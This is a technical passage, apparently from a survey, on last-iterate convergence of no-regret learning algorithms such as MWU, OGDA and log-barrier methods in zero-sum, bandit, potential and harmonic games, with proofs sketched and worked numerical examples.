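2. Because f is convex, f(x̄ₜ) − f(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, x̄ₜ − u⟩ for any fixed u. By step 1, the right side equals ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + (t − 1)⟨gₜ, x̄ₜ₋₁ − x̄ₜ⟩.
3. Convexity also bounds the last product by f(x̄ₜ₋₁) − f(x̄ₜ). Rearranging gives

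 t·f(x̄ₜ) − (t − 1)·f(x̄ₜ₋₁) − f(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩.

4. Summed over the rounds, the left side collapses to T·(f(x̄_T) − f(u)), and the right side is the learner's regret.

Noise in gₜ averages out because the learner fixes x̄ₜ and wₜ before seeing it. A2L relies on a similar idea, but it uses a subtraction that makes it sensitive to small errors. Cutkosky's learner avoids that subtraction by using the slope at the average directly.

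Noise also matters less if it fades near the minimum, as it does when a single model fits every training example. For smooth losses of this kind, Amit Attia and colleagues proved in 2025 that the last iterate of SGD converges at a 1/T rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the step size is well chosen.

### Two players who see only each other's coins

In most of the earlier results, each player sees the opponent's mixed strategy, or at least the expected losses it causes. Muthukumar and colleagues call such players telepathic. In an ordinary repeated game, a player sees only the opponent's action, such as heads or tails, and not its probability. Their paper proves that a large class of good learners can't converge with this feedback.

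The theorem covers games with two actions per player in which every equilibrium is fully mixed, such as matching pennies. It requires three assumptions about each learner.

- Its regret is at most of order √t against any opponent.
- It is *mean-based*, so its strategy in a round depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has used each action.
- It is *monotone*, so in any given round its chance of playing an action only rises, or only falls, as the opponent's frequency of heads increases.

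Under these three assumptions, the pair of mixed strategies can't converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. MWU and other FTRL learners with the usual step sizes satisfy all three.

The main idea applies even when the opponent is already at equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies the column player tosses a fair coin for 9,764 rounds and then shows heads 236 times in a row. Every strategy loses ½ per round on average in the first stretch. Always showing tails loses nothing in the second, so the row player's expected regret is at least the sum of their chances of showing heads in those 236 rounds. MWU's expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 59, so the row player's average chance of showing heads over the second stretch must be ¼ or less.

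So a learner with regret of order √t has to react strongly to a surplus of order √t, but fair coins produce such surpluses by chance. Over 10,000 tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100, and it is 236 or more about 1% of the time. The probability stays about the same at longer horizons if the surplus grows in proportion to √t.

MWU reacts to much smaller surpluses. With the step size tuned to T, a surplus of one standard deviation moves the row player's chance of heads from 0.5 to about 0.09. In the last round, this chance is below 0.25 or above 0.75 with probability about 64%, whether T is ten thousand or a million. Under full feedback, MWU would have stayed at the equilibrium.

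For two learners, Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose both strategies converge to the equilibrium. The column player is then still tossing a coin that is close to the equilibrium coin, so the variance of each toss stays above a fixed level.
2. By a central limit theorem that allows each toss to depend on the past, the column player's count of heads differs from the sum of their chances of heads by an amount of order √t.
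3. Low regret keeps the average of those chances within order 1/√t of equilibrium. With a probability that doesn't shrink, the random surplus is larger than this and the total surplus is of order √t.
4. Because the row player's learner is monotone, every surplus above a certain multiple of √t moves it by at least a fixed amount in infinitely many rounds. The row player's strategy therefore doesn't converge, which contradicts step 1.

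The proof uses monotonicity only in its last step. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without monotonicity, but they proved this only when the opponent is already at equilibrium.

The theorem extends to learners that give extra weight to a fixed number of recent actions, including optimistic learners, which count the latest action twice. After 10,000 rounds, counting it twice changes the opponent's average by at most 0.0001, while coin tosses typically move it by 0.005. OMWU converges when players see each other's mixed strategies, but with ordinary step sizes it can't converge when they see only sampled actions. The theorem also covers adaptive versions of MWU whose step size never falls below order 1/√t, since larger steps only push the player further away. The question remains open for learners whose extra weight on recent actions grows with t, though these might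 not have low regret.

OGDA isn't strictly mean-based, but a rough calculation suggests that it fails too. On f(x, y) = xy, OGDA removes about a fraction η² of the squared distance from equilibrium per round. If each observed slope has an error of variance σ², the noise adds about 2η²σ² per round. The two effects balance when the squared distance is about 2σ², whatever the step size. In matching pennies with observed coin tosses, σ is ½, so the typical distance would be about 0.7. That is more than the distance from equilibrium to the edge of the square of possible strategies, so noise would move the players throughout the square.

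The result depends on how low the regret is. A learner with regret of order t^(3/4) only needs to react to surpluses of that order. After 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, or ten standard deviations. Learners that converge under noise often accept more regret so that they can ignore smaller surpluses.

### Why a good opponent is a bad teacher

Under bandit feedback, where players see only the loss they incurred, the average iterate still converges at a rate of order 1/√T, since standard bandit algorithms have regret of order √T. *The Harder Path* uses games of this form to prove that the last iterate cannot match this rate.

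| Row player's average loss | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each realised loss is 1 or 0, with the averages shown. The row player doesn't know whether ε is, say, 0.05 or −0.05. The column player's only equilibrium strategy in both games is to play left half the time, so they have nothing to learn. The row player should play top with probability 0.588 in the first game and 0.435 in the second. Whatever probability the row player chooses, the gap is at least |ε|/2 in one of the two games.

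Suppose the column player plays left with probability ½ + δ. The average loss of bottom is then ½ − δ/3 in both games. The average loss of top is ½ + δ/3 − 2δε, which differs between the games by 4δ|ε|. The row player can learn which game they are in only from this difference.

- If the column player always plays left (δ = ½), the difference is 0.1. After about 100 plays of top it is twice the standard error. But the gap is at least 0.17 in every one of these rounds.
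- If δ = 0.05, the gap can be as low as 0.017, but the difference is 0.01 and the row player needs about 10,000 plays of top.
- If δ = 0, the column player is at equilibrium and the row player learns nothing.

The best possible rate follows from balancing the two errors. Suppose the gap in round t is of order t^(−a). Then the column player's bias δ is at most of that order. The evidence from one round is proportional to (δε)², so T rounds give evidence of order at most ε²·T^(1−2a). Any ε smaller than about T^(a−1/2) remains undetected, and not knowing its sign leaves a gap of the same order. This gap must also be at most of order T^(−a), so a ≤ ¼. Ignoring constants, a rate of t^(−1/4) gives a gap of 0.032 after a million rounds, compared with 0.001 at the average iterate's rate.

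The theorem measures the gap by its root mean square and rules out only bounds of t^(−1/4)/236 or smaller. This constant is small, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the gap scales but not for predicting its size. For the mean gap, the limit on the exponent is ⅓, because the mean is less sensitive to rare large deviations.

One algorithm in the same work deliberately makes rare deviations. In round t, with probability t^(−1/2), both players explore together by running a standard bandit learner for that round. Otherwise they play the learner's average strategies so far. In a million rounds they explore about 2,000 times, enough to bring the gap of the average strategies to order T^(−1/4). To optimise the plain mean of the gap, they would explore with probability t^(−1/3), or about 15,000 times.

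This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it's a weak kind of last-iterate convergence. The exploration probabilities have an infinite sum, so the players never stop exploring, and when they explore they may play a pair with a large gap. The root mean square goes to zero while bad rounds keep occurring, as in the earlier examples with rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The players also need a shared random number to explore at the same time.

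The lower bound assumes that neither player uses the column player's sampled actions. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a column player who recorded what each of their own actions earned could estimate ε and then signal it by changing strategy. *The Harder Path* acknowledges that "no communication" is hard to define mathematically, but argues that the assumption is reasonable because the column player already knows the optimal strategy.

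### A pull that outweighs the noise

We start with noisy full feedback, before bandit feedback. Each player sees the expected losses of all their actions plus random errors of variance at most σ². OGDA fails here because its pull towards equilibrium is only about as strong as the noise. Adding a pull of strength τ towards a reference strategy, as in the regularised games of the last section, removes a fraction of about 2τη of the squared distance to the regularised game's equilibrium each round, while the noise adds order η²σ². The squared distance therefore settles at order ησ²/τ, which is small when the step size η is much smaller than τ.

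The pull also moves the target to the regularised equilibrium, which has a gap of order τ in the original game. The step size η can't be too small, because the players need about 1/(τη) rounds to get near the target. If η is about 1/(τt), t rounds are enough, and the noise leaves an error of order σ/(τ√t). This matches the error from the pull when τ is of order t^(−1/4), so both errors shrink like t^(−1/4).

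Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, sketch a proof of this rate for players without constraints. They don't track the distance to the regularised equilibrium, which moves as τ shrinks. They track U, the squared length of the regularised slopes, which is zero exactly at that equilibrium. Its expected value satisfies

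Uₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/t)·Uₜ + (a term of order t^(−3/2)).

If U were c/√t, the first term would lower it by c·t^(−3/2), but staying on the curve c/√t requires only half that decrease. The other half can offset the noise once c is large enough. U therefore shrinks like 1/√t, and the slopes like t^(−1/4).

In 2023, Kenshi Abe and colleagues developed another version of the method for noisy full feedback. It keeps the pull at a fixed strength and occasionally moves the reference to the current strategy. Matching pennies shows why τ doesn't have to go to zero. With a quadratic pull of strength 1 towards a reference near the equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium is 1/√5, or about 0.45, times as far from the true equilibrium as the reference was. After five such stages, less than 2% of the original distance remains. Noise limits how close the strategy can get to the regularised equilibrium in each stage,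 so later stages have to be longer.

### Bandit feedback and the log-barrier

Bandit feedback violates the assumption that the errors have bounded variance. To estimate the losses of all actions from one observation, a learner usually divides the observed loss by the probability of the action taken and sets the other estimates to zero. This *importance-weighted* estimate is correct on average, but its variance can be large. Suppose an action has probability 0.01 and its loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate is 100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is almost 50. The variance grows without limit as the action's probability falls, which is a problem for convergence to any equilibrium that leaves some actions unused.

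Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng gave the first last-iterate rate for this setting in 2023. Using entropy regularization, they proved a bound of order t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation. For Markov games, where actions also move the players between states, they proved a slower rate, close to t^(−1/9), when play keeps reaching every state. Cai and colleagues later reached t^(−1/5) in matrix games with a bandit version of A2L.

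The second algorithm in *The Harder Path* uses an entropy pull and unbiased estimates, and converges at a rate of t^(−1/4) in root mean square. Like the regularised methods in the last section, it needs a planned last round T. For T = 1,000,000 and two actions each, the bound for the last round is about 0.22. The bound for an earlier round t is of order T^(1/4)/√t, which is uninformative for roughly the first thousand rounds. Shrinking τ during the run is the natural fix, but the attempt to prove that this works failed because the regularised equilibrium can approach an equilibrium strategy too slowly when that strategy lies on the boundary.

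Fiegel and colleagues solved this problem in April 2026 by replacing the entropy with the *log-barrier* Σᵢ ln(1/x[i]), the penalty that kept the single bandit learner in an earlier section from giving up any action. Suppose again that an action has probability 0.01, its estimate is 100 and the step size η is 0.1. MWU multiplies the action's weight by e⁻¹⁰, which cuts its probability to about 0.0000005, so the player may not try it again for millions of rounds. The log-barrier update instead adds η times the estimate to 1/x[i], which goes from 100 to 110. The probability therefore falls only to about 0.009, before a small adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

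The log-barrier measures each change relative to the current probability, so the relevant size of an estimate is the probability times the estimate. This is the observed loss, which never exceeds 1. For the entropy, the corresponding quantity is the probability times the square of the estimate, which is 100 in this example and is bounded only on average. With the log-barrier, Fiegel and colleagues can therefore bound the effect of the noise in every round, and the argument about Uₜ still holds with more work. They show that, with high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, in all rounds simultaneously. The players don't need to fix the horizon in advance or share a random number.

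The method also works for two-player zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information, like poker, if players remember everything they have seen and done. The rate in t is the same, but each update has to change the strategy at every decision point, including those that play didn't reach.

The exponent of ¼ is the best possible for these guarantees, but the constants may be large. Fiegel and colleagues do not compute them but conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* derives from their proof that the bound scales as d²·t^(−1/4) with d actions per player, compared with d^(1/5)·t^(−1/5) for the bandit version of A2L. Ignoring other constants and logarithms, the t^(−1/4) bound is smaller only after d³⁶ rounds, which is about 70 billion for two actions.

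### Seeing the opponent's action

The lower bound no longer holds if players also see which action the opponent took. In the games with the unknown ε, the row player can then look only at rounds in which they played top and the column player played left. The average loss in those rounds is 2/3 − ε, which differs by 0.1 between the two games even when the column player is exactly at equilibrium. Firms can often see a competitor's price, and a program that plays both sides of a game knows both actions.

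Estimating the table and playing its equilibrium isn't enough, as the following example from Hait and colleagues shows. Here payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and ε is small and unknown.

| Row player's loss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both players choose action 3, the gap is 2ε. To measure ε, one of them has to play action 2 against the other's action 3, and that pair has a gap of 1 + ε. A single learner finds out how good an action is by playing it, but in a game, finding out how good a pair is can require playing much worse pairs. Players who permanently drop bad pairs, as elimination algorithms do, might never learn ε.

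The simplest remedy is for each player to choose uniformly at random from all actions with a small probability α and otherwise play the estimated equilibrium. This adds a gap of order α. The players then sample each entry of the table in at least a fraction α²/d² of the rounds, so their estimates have errors of order d/(α√t). The best choice of α again gives a rate of t^(−1/4), which Hait and colleagues prove for this remedy. Extra information alone therefore doesn't guarantee faster convergence.

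Their own algorithm, from May 2026, spreads the exploration more carefully. It extends the single learner's method of doubling epochs, described earlier, to two players. At the start of each epoch, both players estimate the table, Â, from the previous epoch and play the equilibrium (x, y) of the game with payoff

xᵀÂy + γ·Σᵢ ln(1/x[i]) − γ·Σⱼ ln(1/y[j]).

Since both have seen the same actions and payoffs, they compute the same table without communicating.

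The log-barrier has a different job here, which is to pay for estimation errors. For every row i and column j, the equilibrium conditions of the regularised game give

xᵀÂeⱼ − eᵢᵀÂy ≤ 2dγ − γ/x[i] − γ/y[j],

where eᵢ and eⱼ stand for always playing i and j. The left side is what the two players could gain in total, according to the estimates, by switching to i and j. An action with a low probability therefore looks much worse than the current strategy.

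The estimates for rare actions are also the least accurate, and the true gains may be larger than the estimated ones. With the step sizes Hait and colleagues use, the error connected with row i is at most √d·γ/√x[i], and the term −γ/x[i] offsets it. With d = 16 and γ = 0.01, a row with probability 0.01 has an error of at most 0.4 and an offset of 1. The worst case is a row with probability ¼, where the error is at most 0.08 and the offset is 0.04, leaving 0.04, which is dγ/4. The gap is therefore at most 2dγ, plus dγ/4 for each of the two players, or 2.5dγ in total. Choosing γ of order d/√t gives a rate of d²/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

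The argument still has to deal with a mismatch between epochs. The errors depend on the previous epoch's probabilities, because the players collected the data then, while the offsets depend on the current ones. If an action went from almost never played to common, its old estimate would be poor and its new offset small. Hait and colleagues prove that no probability can grow by a factor of more than 16d from one epoch to the next, and most of the technical work is in this proof.

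This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for players who see only sampled actions. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of an estimated table instead of responding to how often the opponent has used each action, so the random surpluses that disrupt MWU have no direct effect on it. Its guarantee assumes that both players run it, whereas the learners in the theorem have low regret against any opponent.

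In September 2026, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* improved the rate to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on √(d/t), because a game with identical columns reduces to a single bandit problem with d actions, which has the same limit. The method returns to A2L's idea of keeping a hidden pair of learners (u, v) and playing a pair (x, y) that is a weighted average of the hidden strategies. It also mixes in a baseline pair from the previous phase, which limits the gap while the hidden learners are still inaccurate.

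The players collect data with the played strategies (x, y) but need losses for the hidden strategies (u, v). The method reweights each observation by ratios such as u[i]/x[i] and v[j]/y[j] instead of subtracting successive averages. The reweighted estimates have high variance when the hidden and played strategies differ. For example, if the row player's hidden strategy is (0.9, 0.1) and the played one is (0.1, 0.9), the ratios are 9 and about 0.11. They sum to about 9.1, compared with 2 if the strategies were the same.

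Three features of the method keep this variance from accumulating.

- The weight a of the current hidden strategies in the average is the smaller of 1 and d divided by the sum of both players' ratios. In the example, if the column player's two strategies agree, a falls to about 0.18.
- The hidden learners use a multiplicative update with an extra factor x[i]/x′[i], where x′ is the next played strategy. The factor lowers the weight of actions that the hidden strategy uses much more than the played one does. In the regret bound, it produces a negative term proportional to K/η, where K = Σᵢ u[i]²/x[i] measures the mismatch. K is 1 when the two strategies agree and about 8.1 in the example.
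- A small addition to the denominator of each estimate limits its size, at the cost of a slight downward bias.

The variance adds to the regret a term of order ηa²K times the opponent's sum of ratios. Since a times the sum of ratios is at most d, this term is at most of order ηd·aK. With the method's step size, the negative term is larger in magnitude, so the hidden learners' combined weighted regret stays below a fixed bound throughout a phase. OMWU's regret bound also uses a negative term from the update rule to offset a positive term from imperfect information, but there the cause is a moving opponent rather than sampling.

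The next table gives the high-probability bounds for d actions per player, up to logarithmic factors. The last column ignores constants.

| Result | Opponent's actions | Gap in round t | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2023 | unseen | √d·t^(−1/8) | 10¹² |
| A2L with bandit feedback, 2025 | unseen | d^(1/5)·t^(−1/5) | 10⁶ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | unseen | d²·t^(−1/4) | 10¹² |
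| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | seen | d²·t^(−1/2) | 10⁶ |
| *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, 2026 | seen | d^(1/2)·t^(−1/2) | 10³ |

For the method in the last row, with two actions per player and a confidence level of 95%, the parameters in the proof make the first phase last at least 4.7 million rounds. The proof gives no useful bound on the gap during that phase.

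## Do these results hold outside two-player zero-sum games?

Most of these results do not. The average-iterate theorem relies on one player's loss being the other's gain, which is true of few games. In other games, low regret still limits how often each combination of actions can occur, but the players' strategies need not approach a Nash equilibrium, even on average.

### What low regret gives in any game

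In any game, if each player has a regret of at most εT after T rounds, the frequencies of the action combinations played form a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε. If all regrets are sublinear, these frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The fastest rate mentioned so far is about 1/T, which Daskalakis and colleagues proved for OMWU.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash…* uses the game below. Each cell lists the row player's gain and then the column player's, and both players now want high numbers.

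| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the players spend a sixth of the rounds in each of the six cells where somebody gains 1. Both average ½ per round. Each player uses every action a third of the time, so the opponent would have averaged at most ⅓ with any fixed action. This distribution of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but no round is near a Nash equilibrium, because in each of the six cells one player gains 0 and could gain 1 by switching. The average strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium either. If both players chose uniformly and independently, the row player would average 2/9 and could get ⅓ by always playing top.

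Some coarse correlated equilibria are much less sensible than this one. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, recall a result by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that the players in such an equilibrium may use only strictly dominated actions, each of which is worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

If the players' strategies converge and all regrets are sublinear, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. This is because the distribution of joint play over time approaches one in which players act independently, and, as Hartline notes, a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent play is a Nash equilibrium. Low-regret learners that converged quickly in every game would therefore find Nash equilibria quickly, which is a PPAD-complete problem. This is strong evidence against fast convergence in all games, but it doesn't rule out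 slow convergence or fast convergence in special classes of games.

### Games whose regrets can't sum to less than zero

The bound on movement came from adding the players' RVU inequalities, and it needed the regrets to sum to at least zero. In the game above, every cycle through the six cells lowers each player's regret by 1, so the sum falls without limit and the players can keep moving forever.

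Anagnostides and colleagues extend the argument to n players. If the sum of the players' regrets is never negative and everyone uses optimistic mirror descent with a step size of at most 1/(4(n − 1)), total movement stays bounded. If the penalty is also smooth, the earlier guarantee of an ε-equilibrium within about 1/ε² rounds still holds, and play eventually converges.

The main class of games beyond two players is *zero-sum polymatrix games*. Each player is a point on a graph and plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, and the gains of all players sum to zero. Checking the condition on the regrets takes three steps.

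1. A player's gain from a fixed strategy is a sum over neighbours, and each term is linear in that neighbour's strategy. Over T rounds, the fixed strategy therefore earns T times what it would earn against the neighbours' average strategies.
2. The best fixed strategy does at least as well as the player's own average strategy. The players' best fixed strategies together therefore earn at least T times the total gain when everyone plays their average, which is zero.
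3. The players' actual gains also sum to zero, so the regrets sum to at least zero.

With three or more players, being zero-sum doesn't guarantee these results unless the game has this structure. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. That player's regret is always zero, and the other two behave as before.

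The condition also holds for *strategically zero-sum* games, which are two-player games with the same incentives as some zero-sum game. For example, if we start with a zero-sum game and add a bonus to the row player's payoff that depends only on the column player's action, the total payoff changes but neither player's best replies do.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when players can choose any numbers, OGDA can diverge in games arbitrarily close to a zero-sum game in which it converges. For example, OGDA converges when the first player chooses x₁ and x₂ and gains x₁y₁ + 0.005x₂y₂, while the second chooses y₁ and y₂ and loses the same amount. But if the second player's gain rises by 0.01x₂y₂, both players gain from a larger x₂y₂, and they push x₂ and y₂ to infinity together.

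### Potential games

A game is a *potential game* if there is a single function Φ of all players' strategies such that, when one player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, Φ rises by a fixed positive multiple of that gain. For example, if two friends each get a payoff of 1 for choosing the same café and 0 otherwise, Φ can be that payoff.

In potential games, the potential function Φ limits how much the players move, as the sum of the regrets did before. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that under mirror descent with a small enough constant step size η, Φ rises in every round by at least the squared length of the step divided by 2η. Since Φ is bounded, the sum of the squared step lengths is too, even without optimism. The players can use different penalties, and if these are smooth, play again reaches an ε-equilibrium within about 1/ε² rounds. With large steps, play can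 be chaotic.

Even though Φ rises, a good round can be followed by worse ones. Suppose both friends start by choosing the first café with probability 0.501. The pair is almost at the equilibrium where both toss a fair coin, and their possible gains from changing alone add up to only 0.002. As both probabilities climb, that total reaches 0.25 when they pass 0.75. It returns to 0 only when both friends always choose the first café.

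The result also covers *near-potential games*, in which a player's gain from changing strategy alone differs by at most δ from the gain in a potential game. The potential Φ then rises whenever the players are further than order √δ from equilibrium. With δ = 0.0001, they get within about 0.01 of equilibrium, ignoring constants.

### Harmonic games

In 2011 Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed how to split a game into a potential part, where players' interests align, and a *harmonic* part, where they conflict. In a harmonic game, each player's actions have positive weights such that, at every combination of actions, the weighted gains from every switch a single player could make add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, when both coins show heads, the row player would gain 1 by switching and the column player would lose 1. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is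 harmonic, but harmonic games can have many players and needn't be zero-sum.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic FTRL converges to a Nash equilibrium with

(distance in round t) ≤ 2κ·exp(−γη²t)·(starting distance),

where distance is the Bregman divergence and κ and γ depend on the game. The step size η must be small and constant, and the penalty can be the entropy or the log-barrier. The game must also satisfy a mild regularity condition, which always holds for harmonic polymatrix games. There can be many equilibria, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach.

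The proof follows the pattern from matching pennies. In continuous time, a weighted distance from equilibrium stays constant. In discrete time, optimism makes this distance shrink. Plain FTRL makes it grow geometrically in harmonic polymatrix games, as long as play stays within a fixed distance of equilibrium.

The constant in the rate can be very poor, as in two-player zero-sum games. The two-action game on which OMWU was slow is also an example here, because it has an interior equilibrium and is therefore harmonic.

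### Near Nash, or better than any fixed action

For two-player games with arbitrary payoffs, *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash…* proves that if both players use optimistic mirror descent with a smooth penalty and a step size η of order ε², one of two outcomes holds after enough rounds.

- At least one round was within order ε of a Nash equilibrium.
- Both players' regrets are at most −c·ε⁴ηT for some constant c > 0.

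In the second case, the joint record of play is a *strong* coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that a player would have done worse by a definite margin with any fixed action.

1. With a smooth penalty, a round in which neither player moves much is close to a Nash equilibrium. If no round is close, total movement is at least of order ε²η²T.
2. For the player who moves more, the movement subtracted in the RVU inequality outweighs the opponent's movement, so that player's regret falls in proportion to T.
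3. The other player can't have stood almost still. Against a nearly fixed opponent, a player who keeps moving keeps raising their own payoff, and payoffs are bounded. The slower player's movement is therefore at least of order ε⁴η²T.
4. Each step is at most 3η long, so the opponent's movement adds at most order η³ per round to the slower player's regret. That player's own movement subtracts order ε⁴η. With η of order ε² and a small enough constant, the subtraction wins.

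In zero-sum games the regrets can't both be negative, so play must get close to equilibrium.

In the three-action game above, OGDA with η = 0.1 put nearly all its weight on the six cells of the cycle. Both regrets were negative after about 60 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the players averaged 0.479 and 0.503, while the best fixed actions would have earned 0.327 and 0.342. The only Nash equilibrium gives them 0.25 and 0.33, so both players did better by not converging. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will beat the equilibrium, since it compares each player's payoff only with what that player's own fixed actions would have earned.

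Ignoring constants, the guarantee requires 1/(ε⁴η²) rounds, which is a hundred million for ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. It also fails with three players. If the third player's payoff depends only on their own action and they don't start at the best action, their regret stays positive while the other two cycle.

For games with more than two players, Anagnostides and colleagues prove a weaker dichotomy. Either some round is near a Nash equilibrium, or the players' total gain, averaged over rounds, exceeds the *robust price of anarchy* bound, a standard guarantee on total gain when players have low regret.

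### No uncoupled rule of one kind works everywhere

The economists Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules in continuous time. The direction in which each player moves is a smooth function of everyone's current strategies and of that player's own payoffs. They don't assume that players try to improve their payoffs. They proved that no such rule reaches the equilibrium in every game, even if every game has only one. (They also require the equilibrium to attract nearby play at an exponential rate.)

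One example has three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose differently from the next, and at equilibrium in the original game everyone plays each action with probability 1/2.

1. Player 1's equilibrium strategy must make player 3 indifferent, so it depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule can't use.
2. Suppose players 2 and 3 mix evenly and player 1 plays some other probability close to ½. If we change player 3's payoffs slightly, this becomes the equilibrium of a new game, so a convergent rule must stand still there.
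3. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 stands still in the original game too.
4. Near the original equilibrium, player 1's speed therefore doesn't change when only player 1's strategy changes. The same is true of the other two players, so the diagonal of the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) is zero.
5. The diagonal sums to the sum of the eigenvalues, which must be negative if the equilibrium attracts nearby play. This is a contradiction.

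The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in restricted classes of games. In a zero-sum game, for example, players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own, even when the dynamics are uncoupled. Giving players memory also helps. OGDA, which uses the previous loss vector, converges in matching pennies, where GDA doesn't. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some gradient rule with extra memory converges to it from nearby, but each such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two games with the same equilibrium and a rule with memory that converges to it in one game but not the other.

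Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Each player repeats their action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best reply, and otherwise picks at random. Remembering one round isn't enough for all games, but according to *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014), it is enough for almost all two-player games.

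This blind search can be very slow. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the chance that random choices hit the equilibrium twice in a row is about one in a million. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed ε, any uncoupled procedure that reaches an ε-equilibrium in every game with two actions per player needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players.

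### A game whose equilibria form a loop

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that players be uncoupled. Players may know the entire game, but their joint rule must be continuous and deterministic and depend only on the current strategies. The theorem uses a game with three actions per player, in which the Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop.

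A point is *chain recurrent* if play can return to it when we follow the rule and add a few arbitrarily small jumps along the way. Milionis and colleagues say that a rule converges if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria, and they prove that no rule does so in their game. Such a rule would gradually squeeze the whole strategy space onto the loop of equilibria. This is impossible because the loop has a hole, the strategy space doesn't, and a continuous rule can't create one.

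Their informal summary, that any dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium in some games, is stronger than the theorem. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a rule can pick one equilibrium and move all players straight towards it. This rule converges from every starting point in every game, but it fails the theorem's stricter test because its chain recurrent points aren't exactly the equilibria. For example, if the rule stops at every equilibrium it meets, small jumps can carry play around the loop of equilibria and back onto a straight path, so points on that path are chain recurrent without being equilibria.

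The theorem also relies on a degenerate game, and almost all games are nondegenerate. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that passes their test by moving straight towards one equilibrium and slowing down near the others. They also prove a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, which covers a set of games with positive measure for errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. That version requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the ε-equilibria, so a rule that reaches only the exact equilibria also fails the requirement.

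The theorem doesn't apply to random rules either. The straight-line rule isn't a plausible model of learning, because the players have to compute an equilibrium before they can take a step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could always compute the steps of some convergent rule in polynomial time, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm. They proved results of this kind for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open. The known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't settle it, since a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many of them.

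### Which equilibria attract regularised learners?

An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who changes strategy alone does strictly worse. Strict equilibria are always pure. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020), Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under FTRL in continuous time. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. In the café game, the two pure equilibria can attract play, but the mixed equilibrium, where both players flip fair coins, can't.

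The proof extends the earlier volume argument, because FTRL preserves volume in the space of cumulative payoffs in every game, not only zero-sum ones. If we measure payoffs relative to one action, a fully mixed equilibrium corresponds to a single point in that space, so it could attract a whole neighbourhood only if the volume shrank. Play can approach a pure equilibrium without any loss of volume, because the equilibrium action's lead in cumulative payoff grows without limit. If players mix over only some of their actions, the same argument applies to the smaller game containing only those actions.

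Giannou and colleagues extended the result to discrete rounds and noisy feedback, including bandit feedback. They proved that an equilibrium is strict if and only if, for any chosen probability below 1, play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action is better than their other actions by a fixed margin, and its lead outgrows the accumulated noise if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. With bandit feedback, players can use a step size of order n^(−p) in round n and explore at random with probability of order n^(−q), where p is slightly above ⅔ and q slightly above ⅓.

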